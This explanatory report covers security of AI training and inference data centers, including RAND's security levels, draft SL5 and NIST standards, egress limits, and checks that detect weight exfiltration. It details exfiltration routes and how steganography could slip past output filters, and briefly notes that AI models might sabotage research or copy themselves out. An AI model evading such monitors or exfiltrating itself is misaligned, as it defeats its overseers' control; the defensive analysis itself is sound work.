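# Physical and Network Security of AI Training Clusters and Data Centers

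## What an AI data center contains and what attackers want

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of the computers on which companies train AI models and then run them for users. Its physical security includes fences, guards and locks. Its network security controls which machines may exchange data, who may log in, what software may start on a server, and how much data may leave. These measures are mostly ordinary practice in any large data center. AI facilities differ mainly in how valuable a single file can be. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A trained model of this kind is a set of numbers that can fit on a single disk drive.

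Those numbers are the model's weights. Training adjusts them over weeks or months until the model performs well, and anyone who has a copy afterwards can run the model on suitable hardware. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

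### Inside the facility

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. NIST first developed the scheme for scientific supercomputers, which AI data centers resemble.

The computing zone contains the accelerators that train models and run them to answer users' requests. Accelerators are chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. Each one has high-bandwidth memory in the same package, which holds the weights while the chip uses them. No single accelerator can train a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time), so thousands share the job and constantly exchange partial results over the cluster fabric,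 a very fast internal network. Much of that traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA saves time, but it also gives the receiving machine's operating system little chance to inspect the data.

The DGX SuperPOD, a reference design that NVIDIA (2025) published for its customers, has 72 GPUs in each rack, spread across 18 trays. Eight racks make a unit of 576 GPUs, which needs 1.2 megawatts, and the published plans go up to 128 racks and 9,216 GPUs. The largest companies have gone well past that, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), refers to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. At NVIDIA's ratio of power to GPUs, 100,000 GPUs would draw roughly 200 megawatts.

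The data storage zone holds the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training with the extra state needed to resume. Operators need checkpoints because at this scale some hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and according to Guo and Tomlinson, one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. NVIDIA describes checkpoint files as terabytes in size and notes that training stops while the cluster writes them. Because terabytes of weights routinely move from accelerators to storage, defenders cannot treat that movement alone as a sign of theft.

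The access zone connects the facility to the outside world, and staff log in there. An AI gateway receives users' requests, passes them to the right servers and logs the exchange, while data transfer nodes bring datasets in and send data out. Guo and Tomlinson note that a high-security site can rate-limit these gateways. Data leaving a protected network is called egress, and a cap on it is an egress limit.

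The management zone holds the software that schedules jobs, keeps accounts, configures machines and monitors for problems. Administrators reach the hardware through a separate management network, which connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC) on each server. The BMC is a small computer on the server's board that works independently of the operating system. Administrators can use it to restart the server, change how it boots and install new firmware, the built-in software that starts a device before anything else loads. In NVIDIA's design, the switch trays and power shelves also have BMCs.

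A data center also contains operational technology (OT), the control systems that run the building, its power supply and its cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave OT, the perimeter and the staff to a separate NIST effort. That is a reasonable division of labor, but the computers and the building's control systems are connected. The GPUs in NVIDIA's racks need liquid cooling, so the design includes a network link between the cluster and the building management system. NVIDIA presents that link as new with this generation of hardware.

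The networks differ enormously in speed. The figures below come from NVIDIA's design; network speeds are in bits, and eight bits make a byte.

| Network | What it joins | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The 72 GPUs of one rack | 1.8 terabytes per second in total for each GPU |
| Compute fabric (InfiniBand) | GPUs in different racks | 400 gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Storage network | Trays and shared storage | 2 × 200 gigabits per second for each tray |
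| In-band management | Trays, user logins, services, the internet | 200 gigabits per second for each link |
| Out-of-band management | BMCs and the management ports of switches, storage and power units | 1 gigabit per second for each port |
| Uplink | The cluster and the customer's wider network | At least 2 × 100 gigabits per second |

A single rack can send 28.8 terabits per second into the compute fabric, 144 times the recommended minimum for the whole cluster's uplink. The gap may be widening, since Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits per second per GPU for the next generation, four times the figure in the table. Proposals for egress limits rely on the fact that training needs this internal speed but has much less use for external speed.

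The out-of-band network is less separate than its name suggests. NVIDIA writes that BMCs are among the devices that "should be physically isolated from system users", but the design carries their traffic on a virtual network over switches that also carry other traffic. The customer's edge router also receives routes to this network and to the building management system. Whether an office laptop can reach a BMC therefore depends largely on whether the customer writes the filtering rules correctly.

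### From training to serving

Later calculations assume a round figure of one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). Operators often store weights less precisely to save memory and time, and at 4 bits per parameter the same model takes up 0.5 TB. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, but the order of magnitude is sound, since RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024.

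During training, the 2 TB of weights are spread across the memory of many accelerators and are gathered in storage at each checkpoint. After training, the weights are moved to other systems. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service, and installation at another organization that runs the model independently. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the work that requires direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), inference (running the model to get answers), and interpretability research (examining the model's internal workings). Users of a public service only send text to the gateway and get text back, without direct access to the weights.

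Serving a model to users requires more copies of its weights. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, the specification of a newer rack, lists 20.7 TB of GPU memory (a preliminary figure), enough for ten copies of the reference model. Operators would fit fewer in practice because users' conversations also need memory, but a large service still keeps its weights in many racks at once. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at some developers still had weights on their own laptops, a habit she expected to fade. Protecting one copy well does little good if another is easier to steal, and RAND counts less secure extra copies among the known routes to theft.

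### Three aims

The literature focuses mostly on attackers who want to copy a model's weights. Weights are the most concentrated form of a developer's investment, yet they are among the easier secrets to keep because, as IAPS points out, nobody can memorize terabytes of data or pass them on by word of mouth. Ideas about how to train a model are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen.

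An attacker may instead want to do damage. The simplest way is to cut the power or cooling, or to break enough machines that the run stops. Tampering with the training data or the chips' calculations is harder to notice. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers used a technique called Rowhammer on a GPU's memory and substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Rowhammer repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells to flip bits in neighboring rows. Guo and Tomlinson also describe silent data corruption, which can cause similar errors without an attacker. Some defective chips pass factory tests and then return wrong results without any error message. An engineer who sees a run go strangely wrong can therefore attribute the problem to faulty hardware, and will usually be right.

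Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises as rivals approach parity, because a country whose own models are nearly as good has less reason to steal and more reason to slow the other side down. She also suggests that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer that loses even days or weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up, though she grants that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. Unlike the argument about parity, this suggestion depends on a forecast of how fast research would then accelerate.

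The remaining aim is a lasting foothold, meaning hidden control of some part of the facility that survives attempts to remove it. Firmware is the natural place for one. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that an AI data center faces, because firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and malicious code there can persist even when administrators reinstall the system or replace the disks. An attacker who has taken over a BMC can go on to compromise the firmware that boots the server. A customer who rents a whole physical server can do the same, which puts the next customer at risk if they get that machine. A foothold may do no harm for years, but it lets the attacker copy a better model later or interfere at a time of their choosing.

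The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a survey of existing standards, gives nearly the same list: theft of weights and training data, sabotage or poisoning of training runs, and exploitation of hardware and firmware. Security engineers more often speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Copying is a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage harms integrity or availability. A foothold threatens all three before it has harmed any of them, which is one reason to treat it as a separate aim.

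Both insiders and outsiders may pursue any of these aims, and the outsiders' resources vary widely. RAND's five security levels sort defenses by the attackers they can probably stop: SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. A defender at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

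### Three ways out

Sabotage needs only a way in. A thief of weights also needs a way out, and IAPS names three.

The ordinary network is the obvious route for stealing data. It has enough capacity, and a patient thief may hope to hide the transfer in its heavy legitimate traffic. Operators also concentrate their monitoring there. The management network is slower, but it reaches almost every device in the building, and a single port running at 1 gigabit per second could still move 2 TB in under five hours.

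The third exit is a covert channel, a path that nobody built for communication. Malicious software inside an isolated system might vary a server's power draw in a pattern, say, while a receiver elsewhere reads the pattern off the supply line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the standard formula for the maximum data rate of such a channel, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

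C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B the width of the usable frequency band in hertz, and S/N the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose an attacker has a band of 1,000 hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise. Then C is 1,000 × log₂ 16, or 4,000 bits per second, one fifty-millionth of the uplink in the table. That is far too slow for a 2 TB file, but it would transmit a 256-bit encryption key in less than a tenth of a second. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key. Attackers can also pick up keys without an accomplice inside, from signals that hardware gives off unintentionally. IAPS suspects that current AI hardware has poor defenses against these side channels.

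Two other routes fall outside this scheme. The first is to carry a drive out of the building. Each compute tray in NVIDIA's 2025 design contains four 3.84 TB drives, and any one of them is more than large enough to hold the reference model. The second is distillation, in which an attacker sends a very large number of questions to the public service and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The imitation reproduces some of the model's behavior, but the attacker doesn't obtain the weights.

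### Evidence

There is little direct evidence about attacks on AI data centers. RAND found one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The models were Meta's, in early 2023, and Mistral's, in January 2024. Both leaks came from people the companies had given access to, so they provide little evidence of how well a data center withstands a break-in.

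The list may be short partly because data theft leaves the original in place, so victims may not notice it. IAPS points out that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical US networks for months or even years before being found. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, estimates based on published incidents will be too low, especially for the most capable attackers. Their claim is hard to check because it rests on knowledge they cannot share.

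Victims who do notice a breach often don't disclose it. When IAPS wrote, most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. Developers also don't publish their security levels. In 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower, and she described this as her own estimate.

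The remaining evidence is indirect and uneven in quality. Experts give their assessments, and engineers publish designs that few have built. Calculations from file sizes and network speeds are only as good as their assumptions about what the attacker controls. When researchers break into equipment in laboratories, they prove that an attack works on that equipment, but not how often anyone uses it. The documented cases of tampered hardware come from other industries. Physical attacks on data centers are also documented, and they are hard to conceal. Operators describe their own defenses firsthand but selectively, and their agreements with governments and contractors set out what each side has promised to do.

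## Threat assessments and draft standards

Few public cases exist, so people who plan defenses for AI data centers rely mainly on what experts believe attackers can do. Several organizations have collected those beliefs since 2024, and some are now turning them into standards. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale that many of these organizations use.

### How RAND derived its levels

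RAND interviewed 32 people for that report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers also searched the published literature and held workshops where experts could debate in person.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to military takeover. It included an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. It relied on such testimony for only a small number of advanced attacks.

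Each attack then received a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. Success means getting closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. Repeated attempts can make even a low-scoring attack a serious risk. Ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

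RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion because many experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore mean that experts agreed with it or that few of them looked at it.

RAND first assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company aiming only for SL3 can skip the defenses against them. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds with experts, so the final levels also reflect a good deal of judgment that the scores don't capture.

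The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They agreed much less about states, and they differed especially on side channels and on whether an attacker can draw on a large stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed). This makes SL4 and SL5, the focus of most of the later debate, the least certain part of the scale. RAND also studied only the theft of weights, not sabotage or poisoned training data.

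In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND later applied the same framework to ideas about how to train models, describing 44 attacks and another five levels.

### Later assessments

For *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It prioritized problems that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's capabilities to exploit, or span several vendors with no clear owner. It concluded that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, partly because companies tend to spend too little on protection when some of the harm from stolen model weights falls on national security and other firms. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes another assessment, which found that existing data centers and the AI developers themselves are also vulnerable to such attackers.

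In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation reviewed widely used security standards to find where their assumptions fail in a data center with one owner and one tenant, used only to train frontier models. This scope keeps the problem manageable but excludes rented space and serving models to users, both of which are common in the industry.

Guo and Tomlinson also did a gap analysis, but their baseline was scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Guo works in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Tomlinson in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their recommendations are, by their own account, basic: guarding and logging the gateways, verifying every request even from inside the network, checking firmware with dedicated hardware, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. The draft describes threats from insiders and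 the supply chain, but leaves the security of the supply chain, the building and its staff to a separate NIST effort. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. According to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft implements a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Private companies are not required to follow it.

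### The standards in progress

The most detailed draft comes from the SL5 Task Force (2026), a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It aims to give AI developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to that level within six months of deciding to. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others, though being thanked doesn't imply endorsing the whole draft.

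The draft, still at version 0.1, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The web edition, updated on June 4, 2026, lists 43 controls in 10 families. They cover only areas where an organization must start work years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. A complete standard would add these controls to the US Defense Department's existing requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

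Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help, or whether any encrypted long-distance link can be safe from a state. In their draft, insider threats also include AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but the draft contains no measures specific to them yet.

RAND is developing a standard for SL3. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held on July 22 and 23 lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre but gives only the title. At the same workshop, Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data center security standard on behalf of CAISI, and Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", which adapts ICD 705, the US government's rules for secure rooms, to AI data centers. Other talks covered OT and construction, neither of which is in the draft that NIST published days later.

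### What existing standards cover

The Foundation for American Innovation examined existing security standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the NIST control catalog SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the audit scheme SOC 2. It found that many families of controls apply directly to AI data centers. These facilities still need locked doors, managed accounts and screened staff, and the existing standards cover these well.

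The standards don't name weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, so each operator has to decide how to classify them. Checkpoints are hard to classify because each one is both a backup and a portable copy of the model. Guo and Tomlinson want separate security categories for raw data, intermediate data and finished models.

Standards for ordinary networks also assume that traffic passes through points where a firewall or monitoring tool can inspect it. The cluster fabric has no such points, and the volume of traffic would overwhelm most tools. Guo and Tomlinson agree that the speed and complexity of these systems make real-time detection very hard. Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights, whatever happens inside it.

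Two other gaps the foundation identifies concern what happens after a break-in. An intruder who controls the management network can spread across a whole cluster, so the foundation wants operators to give that network their strictest protection. An operator who suspects an intrusion must also decide whether to stop a training run, and stopping wastes expensive computing time. The industry has no agreed names for events such as checkpoint tampering, which makes it harder to prepare for them or compare incidents.

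Emanations and operational technology (OT) get the weakest treatment. SP 800-53 has a control for following national policy on emanations, but commercial operators rarely have a reason to select it, and the foundation found that data center standards seldom recommend adequate measures outside classified facilities. IAPS adds that proprietary chip designs make side channels difficult for independent researchers to study. The documents agree that OT matters, but on little else about it. The SL5 draft has no separate section on OT among its five areas (network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain), although availability is one of its aims.

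IAPS and NIST both concluded that no established security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. They disagree with some of their colleagues about how to write one.

### Extend the catalogs or design afresh

Some want to build on the SP 800-53 catalog of controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay suggests answers and adds guidance for one kind of system. For example, one control requires an organization to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect. The SL5 draft overlay fills in the blank with "AI accelerators" for the zone that holds the weights, and explains how accelerators should prove their identity to each other without trusting the server they sit in. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because SP 800-53 is well tested and widely used, and because an overlay makes it easy to see what is new.

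The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends overlays. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that NIST was already planning a set of overlays for AI systems in August 2025. Those overlays, however, address organizations that deploy AI, not the buildings where it runs. IAPS takes a position somewhere in between and wants a new standard built in phases, the first of which would write down current best practice.

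Another control in the catalog tells organizations to examine incoming data for "unsanctioned information", which the SL5 draft defines as content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models. The draft also states that nobody can reliably detect such content made by a sophisticated attacker, and that a solution depends on research breakthroughs. The requirement fits the catalog, but an operator who adopts it still lacks a working detector.

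Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, go further and see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center. They used STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a safety engineering method that starts from the losses an organization can't accept and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. They listed the steps a data center has to perform, cut every step and feature they could do without, and repeated the exercise. Their resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what may physically enter. Users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. They report that executives liked the method, but their slides contain no comparison of how well the two kinds of design resist attack.

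RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, applies similar thinking to facilities that only run finished models. Its design relies on strict partitions, data diodes (devices that let data pass in one direction only) and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified). RAND considers such a center buildable today with proven technology, but this is an engineering forecast that has not yet been demonstrated, and RAND recommends that someone start on detailed design and prototypes.

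The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the SL5 draft already goes beyond the SP 800-53 catalog where it has to, taking construction rules from ICD 705 that have no equivalent in the catalog. RAND can call for fixed software because a model in service rarely changes, but researchers who train models change their code constantly, and the same rule would severely hinder their work. The case for a fresh design is strong for data centers that only run trained models. For training, nobody has yet shown how to remove enough functions for such a design to work, and an overlay at least gives operators something they can begin to apply.

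### Which facilities need SL5

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but not which attacker to prepare for. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for developers close to fully automating their AI research. They argue that a model with that ability would be worth a billion-dollar operation to a rival state. Each developer would decide for itself which of its models qualify.

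Google DeepMind once recommended a lower security level for nearly the same capability. According to an undated AI Lab Watch post, its safety framework recommended about SL4, and nothing higher, for models that had more or less replaced humans in AI research. Part of the difference must come from the restrictions SL5 would impose. As drafted, it would cut the research network off from the internet and might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

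RAND recommends its own SL5 design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the design's restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national program that would make SL5 available "if it becomes strategically important". The SL5 Task Force takes a similar position, which is easier to defend than the claim that anyone needs SL5 now. Buildings and chips take years to change, so a country that waits for proof that it needs SL5 will be late, but preparing early costs money even if the need never comes.

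A standard's strictness also affects which developers adopt it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US schemes that make companies follow security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They judged that a law could set the strictest requirements and cover every high-risk developer, but at the greatest cost to industry. A voluntary scheme has to stay lenient enough for companies to join. Many developers would probably adopt a standard as demanding as SL5 only if a law or government contract required it, or after a serious scare.

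### Limits of expert judgment

None of these documents measures how much a particular control lowers the chance of theft. RAND's scores can't be used to estimate this because they describe attacks on a company with only SL1 defenses. The rule that assigns defenses to levels identifies which attacks to defend against, but not how well the defenses work. An operator with a fixed budget therefore can't use any of these documents to decide whether to spend the next $10 million on shielded rooms or background checks.

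Agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share contributors and ideas. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, appear in the acknowledgments of both RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 draft. The draft also takes its security levels from RAND. Many of the contributors work for the companies that would have to follow the standards. They know the systems better than outsiders do, but they have a stake in which rules are considered practical.

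Some predictions in this literature would be hard to prove wrong. The assessment in TIME predicted that delivery times for Chinese-made transformers and generators would lengthen, and said this would be a sign that China was diverting parts to its own facilities. But a worldwide rush to build data centers would also lengthen delivery times.

Break-in tests by government teams could provide better evidence. Mitch and colleagues describe, as one option, a legal regime in which such teams try to break into developers' systems. If the teams attacked similar facilities with and without a given control and published even rough success rates, operators could begin to compare controls. The results would still apply best to attackers about as capable as the testers.

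## How long it would take to copy the weights out

One question about theft doesn't depend on expert opinion. Anyone who knows the size of a model and the speed of a network link can calculate how long a copy would take to leave the building:

T = 8S / (B × f)

T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the speed of the link in bits per second, and f is the fraction of that speed a thief can use. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

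The 2 TB reference model is 16 trillion bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, half the minimum uplink in NVIDIA's design, a thief using the whole link (f = 1) would need 160 seconds to copy it. Using 1 percent of the link would take about four and a half hours, and a busy operator might not notice. If the operator limits the link to 10 megabits per second, copying the model would take about 18.5 days, even using the whole link.

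In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argues for egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave a developer's servers. Model weights are very large files, unlike most data that people want to protect, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, which is small enough to be copied out through almost any connection. Greenblatt suggests that, at the extreme, a developer might cap the total amount of data its servers ever upload. Unlike most other defenses, a cap works even if no one has noticed the intruder.

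### How far a thief can shrink the file

A thief can reduce the size S by compressing the weights before copying them. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 0.5 TB, which takes about 4.6 days to move at 10 megabits per second. Often the developer has already compressed the weights, since companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

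Thieves can also compress a model more than companies do, because they have to unpack the file only once, while a company's chips must read the compressed numbers quickly every time they produce a token. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika tailored compression to theft and found that attackers could shrink a model by up to 16 times with little loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. If that ratio holds for a frontier model stored at 2 bytes per parameter, the reference model shrinks to 125 gigabytes (GB).

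| Link speed | 2 TB (original) | 0.5 TB (4 bits per parameter) | 125 GB (16 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 11.6 days |

All of these times assume f = 1. An operator who sets a cap should start from the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also proposes a defense that makes the weights harder to compress. A developer who used it might lose some of the savings from compression in its own service.

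### Honest traffic

An operator can't cap outgoing traffic below what the facility has to send. A site that only trains models mostly sends logs and measurements, so 1 megabit per second might be enough, but a site that serves the public has to send answers to its users.

Suppose such a site produces one million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each. If the model has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The site then sends 17 megabits per second, or 184 GB per day, and a lower cap on outgoing data would cut off paying users. At that rate, copying out the reference model would take about 11 days, and the 4-bit version would take less than three.

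Real services may be more vulnerable. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day. In the comments, a reader put one data center's output at 1 to 10 TB per day and a leading model's weights at 1 to 10 TB. Within those ranges, an amount of data equal to the whole model could leave in a site's normal output in anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

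These are worst cases, because f = 1 means the thief replaces every answer with stolen data. Another reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If the thief replaces only 1 percent of the answers, an 11-day theft takes three years. But operators also leave spare capacity for busy hours, which a thief can use without displacing any answers. If our site averages 17 megabits per second under a cap of 50, the thief could copy out the reference model in less than six days using the unused 33.

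A cap on outbound data protects the weights only if the permitted output is small compared with the size of the model. Training sites and research clusters can often set a cap that low, but a large public service probably can't without further measures.

### Enforcing a cap

The SL5 draft turns the idea into a rule, control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*. NIST's original text requires organizations to prevent data theft and to test their defenses at intervals they choose. The SL5 guidance adds that hardware must limit how fast data leaves each Weight Enclave, the innermost network zone and the only one with direct access to protected weights. Each organization sets its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. The guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the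 boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

The rule requires a hardware limit because an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, can change a limit set in software. A port that can physically send only 10 megabits per second stays that slow no matter who controls the servers behind it.

The operator has to account for every link out of the data center, because a thief's total speed is the sum of what they can get from each one. Using ten links of 10 megabits per second instead of one cuts the copying time from 18.5 days to less than two. One forgotten management port at 1 gigabit per second would make the limits on the other links almost irrelevant. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which a thief controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights.

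Operators also need to track the total amount of data sent out, since a link limited to 10 megabits per second can still send 108 GB per day. A research cluster might manage with a limit of 100 GB over the whole life of a model, which is less than the size of even the 16-fold compressed copy. Our public site would reach that limit in about 13 hours.

Sending less data out also makes a tighter cap possible. The SL5 guidance suggests that responses leave the enclave without "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. Systems that need a lot of data can move into the enclave. A protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

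Operators can also compress the answers. Ordinary text is predictable, so it needs far fewer than 17 bits per token. If compression brought the average down to, say, 2 bits, our site could run on 2 megabits per second, and copying out the reference model would take 93 days. The operator wouldn't have to trust the compression software, because an intruder who switched it off would still face the same slow link, and users would soon complain about missing answers.

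Rate limits apply to connections that the operator allows. A deny-by-default rule blocks all others, which keeps the number of exits small. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had taken a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections from its internal systems and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which relies on the Financial Times, adds that internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. Neither article gives enough technical detail to judge how well this works.

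*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold model weights. Anthropic considered these limits more experimental than its other new measures, many of which follow established practice. To set them, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and it says this has already helped it detect and respond to threats. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

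Anthropic didn't say how low the egress limits were in 2025. It designed these protections mainly against non-state attackers, and states that specifically target the company were out of scope. Its report says the weights may eventually have to move to air-gapped networks and describes egress limits as a step toward that.

### Checking that the answers are real

A public service needs some way to tell whether its answers contain stolen data. Raw weights sent as text would look like gibberish, so Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to flag improbable messages. The filter can be fairly crude, because even if it let out 1 GB of unchecked data each day, copying out a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days, though compression would shorten this. Images and audio are harder to check, and Karvonen suggests that weak models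 could compress them on one side of the boundary and restore them on the other.

A careful thief can get past this filter with steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking messages. When two words are about equally likely to come next, a compromised server can choose one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. The answer reads normally and contains no improbable words.

Rinberg and colleagues try to catch this by recomputing the answers. To choose a token, a model first scores every token in its vocabulary. In one common method, the server then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should get the same token.

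In one proposed design, the service logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all positions in one pass. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of about 460 messages has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

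The recomputed token doesn't always match the original. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the load on the server. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. This affected about 2 percent of tokens in the experiments. The verifier therefore estimates how likely such noise is to explain the original token, and accepts the token if the estimate is above a threshold.

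Without verification, a thief could send about 16 bits in every token. Verification lowers that limit. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the thief's choice among them conveys at most log₂ k bits. At most positions only one token would pass, so the choice conveys zero bits. A token that fails the test counts as "suspicious" if the model itself ranked it highly, say among its top eight, and as "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token can convey at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

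Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most a thief could leak fell below 0.5 percent of what an unchecked server could send. They calculate that a 1 TB model that could be copied out in about a day without checks would take more than 200 days with them. The same factor would increase the 11 days at our site to about six years.

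The paper's abstract says the method wrongly flags below 1 percent of honest tokens as dangerous, but the paper later gives the figure as 0.01 percent. If every token is checked at one million tokens per second, the first figure allows up to 10,000 false alarms per second, while the second gives 100.

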